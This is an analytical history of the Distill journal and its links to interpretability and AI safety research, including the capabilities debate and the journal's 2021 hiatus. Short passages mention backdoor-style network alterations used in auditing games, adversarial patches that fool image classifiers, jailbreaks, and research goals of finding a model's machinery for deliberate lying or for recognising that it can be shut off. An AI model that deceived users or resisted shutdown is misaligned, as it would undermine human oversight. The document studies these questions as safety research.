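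In the acknowledgements, the authors thanked six people for conversations about how interpretability relates to safety: Tom Brown, Catherine Olsson, Daniel Dewey, Ajeya Cotra, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano. Amodei and Christiano had written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" with Olah, and Dewey had investigated Open Philanthropy's grant to the Distill Prize. People who worked on or funded AI safety were therefore discussing interpretability with Distill's authors by early 2018. Researchers routinely thank people for useful conversations, so the list doesn't show that any of them influenced the journal.

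*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* made its safety argument in March 2018, a year after Distill launched. The argument is good evidence of a purpose that both founders were willing to put their names to by then, but weaker evidence of why they started the journal. Olah began combining the article's techniques in early 2017, according to its note on author contributions, so the research was under way at about the time of the launch. But some of the conversations behind the safety argument may have taken place between the launch and publication. Google's announcement introduced the work as part of an effort to answer one of the most exciting questions in deep learning, how neural networks do what they do.

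### Understanding as the main purpose

The next two major articles gave less prominence to safety. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) began *Activation Atlas* by asking what networks have learned that lets them classify images so well. To answer this, they made a kind of map. They ran a million photographs through a network, recorded how its neurons responded to part of each one, placed similar responses near each other, and drew a picture for each small region of the map. A reader can zoom in to see how the network represents animal heads, beaches or fruit.

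The article ended with several uses for such maps. Seeing how a network builds up the idea of a fireboat from windows, cranes and water can give people confidence in it, and can reveal where it "isn't doing what we want". Researchers design networks largely by trial and error, and learn little from each experiment except whether the error rose or fell. The maps might one day give them rich feedback on what each layer is doing. Artists might paint with a palette of learned concepts, dipping a brush into "tree". The article did not name safety among these uses. Finding out where a model misbehaves is relevant to safety, but better feedback for designers would also help them build more capable models.

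One experiment shows how a map might help someone find a fault. While comparing "grey whale" with "great white shark", the researchers noticed a detector that seemed to respond to the red stitching on a baseball as well as to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. They pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, and the network called it a great white shark. They then tried ten such patches, each on 1,000 photographs of the relevant class. The patches produced the intended wrong answer about 40% of the time, or about half the time when the researchers chose the best size and corner.

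As with the barbell's arms, a benchmark score probably wouldn't have revealed this weakness. The map gave the researchers a reason to look for it. They acknowledged that they had picked comparisons that worked well and tested only one network, and that existing automatic methods produce far more effective patches for fooling a network. They also thought the maps weren't yet good enough to help researchers improve their models, because the maps of two slightly different networks were hard to compare.

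In Google's announcement, *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter (2019) wrote that companies were using image networks for everything from tagging photographs to autonomous driving, while how the networks did these tasks could remain "a bit of a mystery". A mistake by a driving system could kill someone, so this lack of understanding is a reason for concern about present-day accidents as well as for curiosity.

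*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) had the more ambitious aim of helping to found a science. It compared the study of neural networks to biology after the microscope. Being able to see cells gave scientists something new to study, as well as making zoology more precise. Olah and his colleagues wondered whether deep learning could gain a new subject in the same way, if researchers were willing to spend thousands of hours tracing individual neurons and the connections between them.

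"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" made three claims that it called speculative: networks contain meaningful features, such as detectors for curves or dog heads; the weights connect these features into circuits that people can understand; and similar features and circuits form in different networks. It had the most evidence for the first two claims and only anecdotal evidence for the third. To show that a wrong claim could still be useful, it cited Theodor Schwann's three claims about cells from 1839, two of which survived while the other was badly mistaken.

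Some people wanted to judge interpretability methods by a benchmark, and others by whether the methods helped users. Olah and colleagues used the comparison with biology to argue for the standard of natural science, which is whether a statement about a network is true and whether evidence could refute it. If researchers really understand a circuit, they should be able to predict what will happen when someone edits its weights. Olah and colleagues ended by answering those who worried that the field would not take such descriptive work seriously. They pointed out that Robert Hooke's drawings of cells were qualitative too, and that microscopes had been neglected for around fifty years before he published the drawings.

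"Zoom In" does not mention safety in its opening or closing. It comes closest to a practical concern when discussing its third claim. If every network had different circuits, researchers would have to concentrate on a few models "of particular societal importance" and hope that these stopped changing every year. The acknowledgements list Amodei, Dewey, Jacob Steinhardt and Evan Hubinger among many colleagues and friends, but do not connect them to safety. The article's admirers also emphasised the science. In a forum post also called *Zoom In*, a reader who had previously written about Olah's views called the article a big step towards making machine learning more like the natural sciences.

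"Zoom In" introduced the Circuits thread, which shows how Distill could help interpretability without stating a safety purpose. The network studied in the thread has around 10,000 neurons, few enough for a group to go through one by one. Such work naturally produces short papers on a single circuit or a small family of neurons, which Distill described as a small and unusual topic for a machine learning paper. The journal therefore invited short, exploratory articles with comments from experts in neighbouring fields, and organised the discussion in an open chat channel. One article explains how the network detects curves and describes an artificial network built by hand using the same ideas.

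The thread gave researchers a place to publish work that didn't fit the usual format. It did more than reduce research debt, because the authors had to discover what these neurons did before they could explain it.

The articles' stated concern with safety did not grow steadily. It was vague in 2017, explicit in 2018, implicit in 2019 and absent from the framing in 2020. The shift could reflect the different subjects, since an article about interfaces raises the question of who will use them and for what, while an article about circuits first has to convince readers that circuits exist. It could also reflect the audience. "Zoom In" says that many machine learning researchers doubted that networks contained meaningful features, and an appeal to safety would not have persuaded them.

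### The article about safety

"AI Safety Needs Social Scientists", published in February 2019, was Distill's clearest safety article, though it was not about looking inside networks. In it, Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, both then at OpenAI, argued that researchers who want to train AI to do what humans want need to study humans. They were concerned about methods that learn people's values by asking them questions. People have limited knowledge, reason badly under some conditions and have biases, so a training method could work as intended and still produce a system with the wrong aims.

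Irving and Askell's main example was debate, a proposed training method in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person decides which made the better case. The method is safe only if people are good enough judges. In 2019, AI systems could not yet argue about complicated questions in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell proposed experiments in which people would play the debaters as well as the judge. Social scientists, who know how to design such experiments and interpret what people do in them, could begin without waiting for better AI.

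Irving and Askell's proposal and the one in "The Building Blocks of Interpretability" both respond to the difficulty of supervising a system through human feedback. The 2018 article suggested showing the human judge the model's internal workings, and Irving and Askell wanted to find out how well people do at judging. The ideas complement each other because an interface that shows a model's reasoning is of little use if it misleads the person reading it.

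The article's publication shows that by early 2019 the editors considered the long-term safety of AI a suitable subject for a machine learning journal, even in a paper that mostly called for a different discipline to get involved. This was not much of a departure, since the journal's guidelines allowed non-technical essays on subjects as far from machine learning as public policy. Safety researchers who could meet the journal's standards evidently had a place to publish.

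Distill may have published "AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" more because of personal contact than because of any editorial plan. Irving and Askell worked at the same laboratory as Olah, who had recently moved there. Distill published 30 more papers in the next two and a half years, and none of their titles or summaries mentions AI safety. Some probably would have if the editors had wanted to make safety a regular subject.

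## The safety case for Distill as stated in 2019

"The Building Blocks of Interpretability" argued in 2018 that looking inside neural networks could make them safer, but it did not make a safety case for a journal. Evan Hubinger set out that case in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, which he posted on 1 November 2019 on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for safety researchers. Olah was then leading Clarity, OpenAI's interpretability team. Hubinger wrote that Olah had thought a lot about how interpretability work might make advanced AI safer, but that nobody had really recorded those thoughts.

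### From academic credit to safer systems

In this argument, academia rewarded researchers for setting benchmark records even if they didn't know why their techniques worked. Olah wanted the field to move to what Hubinger called deliberate design, in which researchers build models from an understanding of why they work rather than by trial and error. Much of the field would catalogue what existing models do instead of building new ones. For example, Clarity had found that many image networks detect left-facing and right-facing dogs separately and then combine the two detectors.

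Researchers who know how a model works should be better at foreseeing when it will fail. In 2019 it was normal to know nothing about how one's model worked inside. Olah also thought that if even partial understanding became normal, the remaining ignorance would start to look alarming. He compared this to bridge building. Someone who has only seen bridges built by piling up wood may not realise what there is to worry about when the next bridge is bigger, but once she has seen an engineer analyse a bridge's structure, she will notice when nobody has done so.

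This is a claim about professional habits, and partial understanding could instead make people less careful. An engineer who has done a few sound calculations may trust a bridge more than she should, and a researcher who understands a tenth of a model may feel reassured about the rest. Hubinger gave no example of a field in which partial understanding had made people more careful.

Deliberate design was one of four ways in which Olah thought interpretability might help with safety. In his order of importance, they were:

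1. Researchers could audit a model before releasing it, and start again if it had learned the wrong thing.
2. They could design models deliberately and so avoid more of their failures.
3. They could give a model feedback during training on how it reached an answer, as well as on the answer.
4. They could use a model as a "microscope", studying what it had learned about the world without letting it act there.

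Clarity practised auditing as a game. One researcher altered a network, perhaps so that it labelled any image containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle, and another had to work out the change using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's mistakes. A single team can audit a network, and a single company can give its models feedback on their reasoning. Deliberate design depends much more on the field changing its habits, so a journal had most to contribute there. Microscopes would also need such a change, but Olah agreed that they were unlikely to compete with systems that act for themselves, and he mostly bet on the other three approaches.

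All four ways require people to understand large networks, and Olah was unusually hopeful about this. He thought researchers could in principle translate a network into readable code, though the result might be as long as the Linux kernel. He expected networks to become easier to read as they approached human ability, because weak ones lack the capacity to form clear concepts. Beyond human ability, he expected the concepts to stay clear but become increasingly alien. His evidence was that stronger image networks had proved easier to interpret than weaker ones.

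Daniel Filan, who reviewed the post about a year later, was not persuaded, because a system may use simple concepts that outsiders still can't recover from its wiring, as neuroscientists find with human brains. In *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah said the largest circuit anyone had carefully understood by 2021 had about 50,000 weights, while the largest language models had hundreds of billions. Ben Pace argued in the comments on Hubinger's post that even readable code is very hard to secure if it wasn't designed for security from the start, so a more transparent model isn't necessarily a safer one.

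### The journal as an adapter

Researchers will not take up a new kind of work unless they can make careers of it. According to Hubinger's post, Olah founded Distill to address this by acting as a sort of "adapter" between the traditional way of evaluating research and the new style. Distill would let an author publish an interactive study of a network while her university kept counting papers and citations.

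Hubinger described three features that made this possible. Distill published papers that visualised machine learning systems, and even papers that only explained an idea more clearly. It looked enough like a conventional journal for other academics to take its papers seriously and cite them. It also supported the interactive diagrams that interpretability research often needs.

Olah thought interpretability had other attractions for researchers. It was open to those who could not afford to train the largest models, still had many easy discoveries left, and appealed to people who valued traditional science. He also hoped to recruit neuroscientists and systems biologists, who already knew how to study circuits and would find experiments much easier to run on artificial networks.

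The argument has several steps. Distill gives unusual work academic credit, which lets people build careers on it. Enough people do so to change how the field designs models, and the new habits make dangerous failures easier to foresee and harder to ignore. Hubinger had some evidence for the first step, since Distill's expository articles had become widely used references. He gave reasons for the later steps but did not show that anyone had begun to design models differently because of the journal.

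The post's argument is mainly about interpretability. It discusses explanations of existing ideas only briefly and does not mention research debt. An article that explains a known technique might still help safety indirectly by getting readers used to asking why the technique works, but this connection is weaker than the one Hubinger drew for interpretability research.

### How far the argument was Olah's

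Hubinger warned readers that he was giving his interpretation of what Olah believed, "not necessarily what he actually believes". A forum member called orthonormal thought the content very valuable but described the genre as "weird intellectual ghostwriting". Olah replied that the post was a "pretty accurate description of my present views" and thanked Hubinger for capturing them. The post is therefore good evidence of what Olah thought in November 2019, although he did not go through it claim by claim.

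Hubinger's 2019 post is weaker evidence of why Olah founded Distill in 2017 than of what he believed in 2019. Its remark about the founding concerns a decision made more than two years earlier, and Olah endorsed the post as an account of his present views. He didn't correct the remark, as he might have if it were false, but he would have had less reason to object if it was only selective. The 2017 announcements had said that unusual work deserved academic credit, but not that this credit would change how people design models and so make AI safer. Hubinger was writing for readers who cared about safety, and would naturally have emphasised the connection to it.

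The post's idea of using neural networks as instruments for studying the world is older than Distill. Hubinger quoted Olah's blog essay "Visualizing Representations", which "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had cited in 2016. In it, Olah compared a neural network to a telescope and wrote that what one learns about the stars is more remarkable than what one learns about the telescope. But in the passage Hubinger quoted, Olah presented networks as a way to understand data, not as a safer alternative to AI that acts.

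In *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, a 2021 conversation with Rob Wiblin, Olah again described Distill as an "adaptor", this time between "weird artifacts that aren't normal scientific papers" and the academic system. As in 2017, his reason for the journal was that good explanations did little for their authors' careers, though he had come to doubt that this was the main obstacle. He did not mention safety as a reason.

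This omission is harder to explain than those of 2017. Wiblin's podcast was about the world's most pressing problems, its listeners were interested in AI safety, and Olah had already said that he studied networks partly for safety reasons. Olah may have talked about exposition because Wiblin had introduced the topic as explaining complex things well. But the companion interview dealt with safety at length, and when Distill came up there, Olah said he mostly published in it because it allowed interactive visualisations.

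Olah did give a strategic reason for the research itself. He hoped that showing that people could understand at least small parts of a network would persuade society that the problem was worth investing in. This is close to Hubinger's idea of redirecting the field, but Olah was talking about the work on circuits, not the journal that published it.

On the simplest reading of these accounts, Olah wanted academic credit for this kind of work all along, and by 2019 he also had an argument for how it could serve safety. He may have had that argument in 2017 without publishing it, but neither Hubinger's post nor the interviews say so.

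### Carter, Nielsen and the people around Distill

In his comment on Hubinger's post, Olah credited a community "loosely clustered around Distill" for whatever safety researchers might find new in his views. He wrote that Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen had deeply influenced the idea of using AI as a microscope, and that Nick Cammarata had coined the term "microscope AI". He added that not everyone in this community would agree with him, especially about safety and strategy.

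This makes it risky to treat the post as the position of Distill's editors. Neither Carter nor Nielsen joined the discussion. Gabriel Goh, a member of Clarity who had written Distill's article on momentum, took part but did not discuss the journal's purpose. He answered a question about how faithfully people could translate a network into code, saying that a translation should be able to replace the original without reducing its accuracy.

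Carter and Nielsen's 2017 Distill essay was about tools that extend human thought, and Olah applied its main idea to safety in the 2021 interview on neural networks. When Wiblin asked whether people could understand a system much cleverer than themselves, Olah quoted the designer Bret Victor. Victor argued that people can see cells and galaxies only because they built instruments that adapt these things to human eyes, and that they could build similar tools for thoughts they can't yet think. Olah considered this a deep analogy for interpretability and cited the essay as a development of the same idea.

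Olah also said he would find it sad if people lived happily in a world they no longer understood, even if AI turned out to be safe. He preferred a "much more humane" future, where people could still reason about what was going on. Nielsen had written in 2017 that Distill was connected with "humane AI", but had not explained the phrase. Olah's use of the word is only a hint that Nielsen's phrase could have covered both better tools for thinking and a concern about where powerful AI might lead, because Olah was speaking four years later and did not refer to Nielsen's remark.

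### Whether better understanding speeds up AI

If researchers understand their models better, they may also build more powerful ones. Hubinger himself raised this objection to Olah's views and conceded that interpretability probably would speed up capabilities. Olah agreed that this was partly bad but was willing to bet that the benefits would outweigh it.

His bet depended on a comparison with neural architecture search, in which a computer tries out many network designs automatically. If deliberate design can beat such methods, AI progresses faster, but the field also moves to a safer way of working. If it can't, neither happens. Suppose deliberate design wins with probability *p*, the resulting gain in safety is worth *S*, and the harm from faster progress is *H*. Its expected net benefit is then

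p(S − H).

A small *p* shrinks both the benefit and the harm but does not change which is larger. Auditing may be useful even if deliberate design fails, so its value is additional. Hubinger made the argument in words and did not estimate any of these quantities.

The commenter Raemon was cautious about the argument because he found it so clever. He worried that opaque methods might never produce general intelligence, but that moderately well-understood designs could do so without being reliable enough to align. Partial understanding would then be more dangerous than none, because the field would suffer the harm *H* before it got the gain *S*.

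Hubinger replied that evolution had produced general intelligence by blind search and that opaque methods were already quite powerful, so they could probably produce it eventually. He saw transparency research as opening new routes to advanced AI that were easier to align. If one of these turned out to be the fastest route, even developers who cared only about speed would choose it, and so build safer AI. Hubinger left open whether one of them would be the fastest.

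Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, thought Raemon's worry seemed plausible only because safety researchers habitually separate capabilities from alignment. In most of science and engineering, he argued, people make useful things that do what they want by understanding the parts and putting them together deliberately. Things put together at random either fail or have unintended side effects. Trial and error seems to work well in AI because outsiders don't see the many failed attempts. On this view, better understanding leads directly to AI that does what people want. Raemon's danger zone requires a more complicated story about where the field is and where it is going, so Shah considered it less likely from the start.

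He added that if the danger zone were real, the field would reach it before it reached safety and everybody would die, unless researchers leapt over it or worked in secret. This overlooks the possibility that people would notice a system was dangerous and decline to use it. Shah's general rule is reasonable, but it isn't evidence about neural networks. He also accepted that his view would be much less accurate if AI advanced in a sudden jump. Raemon still gave his worry a moderate probability.

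Olah answered that he expected significant benefits from interpretability before it accelerated capabilities, and he thought some had already arrived. He considered trial and error and automated search "formidable competitors" to deliberate design, which would need a great deal of progress to catch up. If interpretability had already seemed to be speeding up AI, he would have been a bit more cautious. His best example of a capabilities gain was the checkerboard article, but he pointed out that its main result was a model that did what its makers intended, more than a higher benchmark score.

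This is a better defense of interpretability research than of the journal. Distill could contribute to safety by winning over the field, but if deliberate design is too weak to speed up AI, it is also too weak to do that. The early benefits would have to come from something like auditing, which a few specialists could do without changing anyone else's career.

Steven Byrnes, another commenter, suggested separating two kinds of understanding. Researchers can learn what the weights of one trained model do, which he thought was great for safety. They can also learn why a certain design or training method works well, which he thought helps capabilities a lot and safety very little. He expected the field to pursue the second kind anyway, so he thought people like Olah were needed for the first.

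Olah replied that many people expect the first kind to lead to the second, because it could give researchers the richer feedback on their experiments that "Activation Atlas" had described as a hope. In one image network, for example, the neurons that detect three-dimensional curvature all form in the same place, which suggests where to add neurons to improve curvature detection. But he added that while his team was working this out, someone else had added layers at random, tried a dozen other changes, and got much better results.

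He also reported that in 2018 he had interviewed researchers he respected at leading groups about what would make them care about interpretability. Almost all wanted it to give them "actionable steps for improving their model". He concluded that interpretability would grow much faster if it could do this, but that it would then also help capabilities.

This is a serious difficulty for any plan to redirect the field, because the most effective way to recruit researchers may also be the most dangerous. It also gives the adapter a use that neither Hubinger nor Olah mentioned. A journal could attract people to interpretability with citations and academic standing before the subject had improved any models. Distill's rewards were a weaker incentive than a better benchmark score, but they did not depend on making AI more powerful.

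In 2021 Olah told Wiblin that he still knew of no very compelling case in which understanding a network had become a tool for improving it. He called the prospect a double-edged sword and partly liked that his research hadn't generally made models more capable. This fits his prediction about capabilities, although less than two years had passed. The safety benefits were also modest. Interpretability researchers had found things to worry about, but he didn't yet know of anyone who had used such a finding to fix a model.

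In the same interview, Olah said he did not consider progress in capabilities harmful in itself, but worried about races in which companies cut corners on safety. If he was right, the harm from a Distill article would depend both on whether it helped someone build a better model and on whether it made competition worse. By then Olah had helped start Anthropic, which trained large models to study their safety, so he had a professional interest in this view as well as reasons for it.

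Olah also said he felt safer when people designed networks systematically instead of taking "shots in the dark". His example was the study of scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size, its training data and the computing power used to train it. But researchers can use these laws to plan a model without examining its neurons. The field could therefore become much more systematic and still know very little about what its models have learned, so it would lack most of the understanding that Olah had hoped would make people notice their ignorance.

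The dispute on the forum was almost entirely about interpretability, and the case is different for articles that explain existing techniques. Olah told Wiblin that his most widely read piece, a tutorial on a type of network for processing sequences such as text, has had several million readers. Anyone who learned the technique from it could immediately use it to build something more capable. DeepMind's researchers had recommended Distill in 2017 partly because clear communication advances the state of the art. So exposition speeds up capabilities more directly than interpretability does, and its benefits for safety are less direct. The size of the effect is unclear, since many of these readers would have learned the technique elsewhere, but more slowly.

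### Publishing openly and changing the field

Filan's review also questioned whether the adapter was strong enough. He considered Distill an interesting step towards making interpretability academically rewarding, but thought the work still took too much effort for the reward, compared with an enterprising machine learning researcher's other options. He asked for a more detailed account of what would redirect the field, ideally through measures that would work only if the change was a good idea. Academic credit doesn't obviously meet this condition, because a respected journal can attract people to a dead end as well as to a promising subject.

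Some researchers doubt that the field needs more understanding. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay on Stanford University's website, describes the view that AI is a branch of engineering, where concrete results matter more than something as vague as "understanding". A milder version holds that gathering evidence messily takes less effort at this early stage than stopping to look for deeper theories. Better access to academic credit would do little to persuade people who believe this, since they think the old style of research is working.

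Later safety researchers, including Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, returned to the objection about capabilities. Segerie argued in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) that interpretability could be harmful, because methods good enough to help with safety could well be useful for capabilities too. This challenges Olah's hope that safety would benefit first for a time. Segerie also thought it better to pursue each goal directly than to mix many together, which implies that someone who wanted safer AI would not start with a general journal of clear explanation.

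Richard Ngo strongly disagreed with Segerie, replying that this was the wrong way to reason about new scientific research because breakthroughs open up possibilities that are very hard to imagine beforehand. This is a fair defence of exploratory work like Distill's articles on circuits, but some unforeseen possibilities are dangerous.

A more specific dispute concerned H3, a language model design. Safety researchers on Twitter worried that interpretability work had led to an advance in capabilities. A commenter on *Interpretability externalities case study*, a LessWrong post about the episode, said these worries helped prompt a wider debate about publication, but did not think H3 should change anyone's mind much in either direction. Another observation in the discussion was that almost all attempts to build extra structure into networks eventually lose out, with a few exceptions such as attention,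 which lets a model weigh different parts of its input. This agrees with Olah's view that deliberate design has trouble competing. But a single success can matter more than many failures, since attention became a basic part of modern language models.

In that wider debate, *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*, one commenter argued that researchers should probably hold back any result they strongly suspect will advance capabilities, but did not think interpretability was likely enough to do so to need special caution. If this is right, most of what Distill published was harmless, but if not, the adapter has an awkward side effect. Researchers get no academic credit for findings they keep private, so a journal that rewards publication gives them a reason to release results that a cautious researcher might hold back.

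Recent work has also reopened the question of what interpretability researchers should get credit for. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, by Orgad, Barez and colleagues, responds to growing concern that much of the research has had little practical effect. It argues that the field mainly lacks suitable criteria rather than new methods, and that it should judge findings by whether they enable concrete decisions and interventions outside interpretability. This is close to what leading researchers told Olah they wanted in 2018, except that findings would also count if they led to a decision not to release a model, not only if they improved it.

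*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns about letting measurable results decide which work continues. Interpretability methods take extra effort, but they have to compete on the same score with methods that ignore a model's insides. The work that scores best then continues, whether or not it helped anyone understand the model. Olah had the same complaint about machine learning benchmarks.

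## The journal's closure in 2021 and research distillation since

On 2 July 2021 Distill's editors announced that the journal would take a one-year hiatus, which they might extend indefinitely. They would finish the papers already under review, and authors could keep adding to the published threads. Others could use Distill's free template to publish articles on their own websites, or submit them to a venue such as VISxAI, a workshop on visual explanations of AI. Olah, Nick Cammarata, Sam Greydanus and Janelle Tam drafted the announcement for the editorial team. The journal has not reopened to submissions.

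### Two premises the editors gave up

In Distill's hiatus essay, the editors called the journal an adapter between traditional and online publishing, the same comparison Hubinger had used in 2019 to explain its value for AI safety. The idea was that academic credit from a journal would lead authors to produce more explanations and interactive articles, but after four years the editors no longer believed this.

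Distill's editors had assumed that a journal makes institutions take unusual work seriously. By 2021 they thought that more liberal institutions would respect a very good article wherever it appeared, while more conservative ones were not persuaded even when it appeared in Distill. On this view, a journal helps only authors whose institutions would accept an article in a journal but dismiss it on a website, and the editors evidently thought there were few such authors.

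Distill's editors had also assumed that authors were held back mainly by having nowhere to publish. They now believed that the main obstacles were the effort and the unusual combination of scientific and design skill that these articles require, neither of which a new venue supplies.

The editors had changed their minds since Distill's 2018 update, in which they wrote that the journal served researchers mainly by making non-traditional work legitimate and by showing what was possible. To look like a primary academic publication, Distill also had to turn away articles that authors had formally published elsewhere in much the same form, and it was wary of those they had published informally. If the journal's name did little for an author's career, authors got little in return for these restrictions.

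The editors gave no figures for either conclusion. They had not surveyed hiring committees or followed the careers of Distill's authors, so they hedged. They were well placed to see what authors struggled with, but only among people who had already decided to attempt an article. A researcher who never began one because her department would not count it had no reason to write to them. The editors therefore had better evidence that people give up on articles because of the effort than that lack of credit doesn't deter people from starting.

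### Mentors who also had to judge

The largest part of the editors' work was giving feedback and mentoring authors. In 2018 they estimated that this took 20 to 80 hours per article. In 2021 they wrote that helping some early authors with diagrams, writing style and the structure of the explanation had been like writing a short article themselves. They had reduced this help over the years, but each article still took significant work.

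A journal turned out to be a poor way to provide this help. Ideally, a mentor joins a project early, works with people who share her interests, and takes on only as many as she can manage. An editor works with whoever submits, often after the author has settled the article's foundations and it is too late for the most useful advice. Many authors also had no idea how much work remained.

The editor's two duties also conflicted, because she might spend weeks championing an author and then have to decide whether to reject the article. The editors had already complained in 2018 that these "paralyzing dual roles" made some reviews slow and indecisive. That August they changed the review policy, planned to replace individual mentoring with help that could reach many authors at once, and began looking for more editors. They also considered expanding into other disciplines, because so few people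 in machine learning could write or edit this kind of article. In 2021 they described the same conflict again, so the changes had not solved it.

Several volunteers burned out, so the editors concluded that the journal's structure was partly to blame. They named two causes. First, their goals conflicted. They wanted to mentor people but had to reject some of them, and they wanted to write articles themselves while running an independent venue. Critics had made the second conflict worse by treating the editors' own articles as a sign of corruption. Second, nobody had settled how much an editor owed an author. With very high standards and no clear limit, the editors constantly felt they were falling short.

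Distill's editors had hoped to make review faster and more helpful than at an ordinary journal, but by 2021 they were tired, and their process was slow and fairly conventional. They thought a half-hearted Distill could do harm, because it wasted authors' time and might discourage someone else from starting a better journal. People also kept citing it as a model for academic publishing, which embarrassed editors who no longer believed in the model. They considered handing the journal to others but preferred to preserve it as it was, because they thought much of its value came from an odd and personal vision.

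Money might have helped, though perhaps less than one would expect. When people interested in effective altruism later discussed funding a revived Distill, one commenter thought it would need at least two full-time editors who shared the same vision. The commenter expected junior staff to add to the load at first, because for months training them would take longer than doing the work oneself. According to Oderinwale's *Distilling Research at Scale* (2025), each Distill article took a visualisation expert, a web developer and a subject specialist. Oderinwale thought the team had made excellent things but had not made them easy for others to copy. Oderinwale proposed reusable diagrams that authors could embed in their own papers, Wikipedia-style contributions from readers, and grants or academic credit for distillers, but also warned about relying on readers, since most papers on alphaXiv,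 a site where anyone can comment on preprints, have no comments.

### What the closure leaves standing

The editors had rejected a remedy, but they did not withdraw the claim that badly explained research takes readers far more effort than it saves authors, and they had no new evidence about it. Their emphasis on effort and rare skills agrees with "Research Debt", which had said that distillation can take as much understanding as discovery. Their first conclusion is harder to reconcile with the essay's complaint about careers. If liberal institutions already respect excellent explanations, some would-be distillers can earn credit but lack the time or skill.

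Distill's editing could still have been worth doing even though it burned out the editors. By August 2018 the journal's 12 papers had 2.9 million views, or about 240,000 each. By the method Olah and Carter had used for Olah's blog, an editor who spends 50 hours (180,000 seconds) on an article saves as much time as she spends if she saves each viewer three-quarters of a second. Many of those viewers must have closed the page at once, but even if only one in a hundred read the article, saving each of them 75 seconds would have been enough. Readers benefited greatly, but the work wore out the editors because they received almost none of the benefit. Editors thus took on the same mismatch between effort and benefit that leads researchers to write hastily.

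The editors now recommended self-publication for most papers. Physicists in many areas already rely on a preprint server, and the machine learning researcher David Ha had used Distill's template to build a separate website for each project. Olah had left his blog in 2017 partly because he needed a neutral place where people from several organisations could publish together. A project website meets that need because it belongs to no single author or institution.

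The editors also doubted that ordinary peer review was worth the effort. They wrote that it matters a great deal that nobody publishes false results about COVID, but that for every paper like that, there are thousands whose only readers are the few specialists who would also review them. In an informal review, the author has a strong incentive to organise things quickly, and the colleagues she asks are trying to help her rather than decide whether the paper should be published. The editors had seen from Distill's discussion articles that reviewers work far harder when they think a paper matters and their comments will count as a contribution. They conceded that journals can protect readers from errors and give feedback to junior researchers who have no one else to ask, but suspected that there were better ways to do both. They didn't say how a student without well-connected colleagues would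 find informal reviewers in the meantime.

The editors judged Distill as an attempt to change scientific publishing, never by whether it had made AI safer. But the safety case that Hubinger recorded in 2019 began with academic credit for interpretability research, and the editors had stopped believing that a journal could do much to provide that credit. This removes much of the safety reason for running a journal, though people concerned with safety still have reason to do the research and explain it well.

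### The Transformer Circuits Thread

Olah continued his interpretability research at Anthropic, the AI company he had helped start. In December 2021 the company published a long paper on transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, on a new website. *Transformer Circuits*, a notice on the AI Alignment Forum, named Olah, Neel Nanda, Catherine Olsson and Nelson Elhage among the people responsible. Carter, Olah's co-author on "Research Debt", also joined the team, making them colleagues again. By April 2024 they were advertising jobs together in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024).

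On the front page of Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the team asked whether people could reverse engineer language models into programs that humans understand, and said Distill's Circuits thread had inspired them to try. They thought interpretability benefits a lot from interactive articles, and previously they would have submitted to Distill. Since it was on hiatus, they followed Ha's example and made a website. The original Distill thread appears at the bottom of their list of articles, as the start of the same project.

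They kept the interactive diagrams and the thread format, in which short pieces on one subject accumulate. They also published exercises, rough video talks, and a tool that connects the programming language most researchers use to diagrams on a web page. The tool reduces the effort needed for each article, which the hiatus essay had identified as the real limit. The larger change was that the people doing the work were now paid for it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), published on the site, has 27 authors, including Olah and Carter, and lists Anthropic as their affiliation. Few university groups could assign that many people to a single article.

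The thread lacks Distill's independence. Olah had complained in 2017 that a company's blog excludes outsiders, but the thread's team said only that it might host collaborations with other institutions. No independent editor decides what appears there. Anderson had accused Distill of being a corporate journal that hid its owner. The thread is much closer to a corporate journal than Distill was, though its team doesn't hide this.

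Self-publication also let the team share early results, which Distill's editors had wanted to do but never managed. In 2018 the editors had worried that their standards encouraged authors to hold back early results until they were fully mature. Of the 15 pieces that the thread added between March 2022 and March 2024, five are collections of small updates. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023), the team asked readers to treat the contents like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting rather than a finished paper.

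One of these updates corrects an earlier article. The team had trained a very small network on invented data and found that it memorised individual examples when it had up to about 1,000, and learned the general pattern when it had more than about 10,000. They could not tell what the network was doing between those sizes, and worried that its behaviour there contradicted their main theory of how networks store concepts. Adam Jermyn, Olah and Tom Henighan reported that this middle region was largely an artifact, because training had not found the best available solution. When they trained the network more carefully, memorising gave the lowest error up to about 500,000 examples, although the network gradually changed from memorising single examples to memorising clusters of similar ones. In another update, the team said it was less confident in an example it had used to illustrate a different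 idea.

A conventional journal would probably not have published either note, and other researchers could have spent months building on the mistakes. But "Research Debt" had objected to researchers who publish rough ideas and then abandon them, and an outsider who wants to know what the team now believes has to read the updates as well as the papers.

The team has stated a safety purpose more plainly than Distill ever did, though the site's front page doesn't mention one. In the same 2023 collection, Olah and Jermyn wrote that their "primary motivation" for this kind of interpretability was the belief that it may ultimately contribute to the safety of AI systems. They then listed what they would most like to find inside a language model, including machinery for deliberate lying, planning, working out a user's emotional state in order to influence it, and recognising that it is a model that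 people can modify or turn off. They also wanted to know why "jailbreaks", or tricks by users, can get a model to do harmful things it was trained to refuse.

This 2023 statement is about research at Anthropic, so it doesn't show why Distill was founded. It also gives safety as the reason for studying the networks, while the front page gives a scientific reason for explaining them with interactive articles. Distill's 2017 About page had combined the two in a single sentence about transparent techniques and safe control.

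A paper from the summer of 2026 shows what has replaced the journal's review. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) drew on a theory from neuroscience. Most of what a brain does, such as adjusting posture, happens without the person's awareness, while a small part is available to report and reason with. According to the theory, this part passes through a shared "workspace". Gurnee and colleagues reported that the middle layers of a language model contain something comparable, a limited set of internal states that the model can put into words. Anthropic published a plainer account for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), on 6 July.

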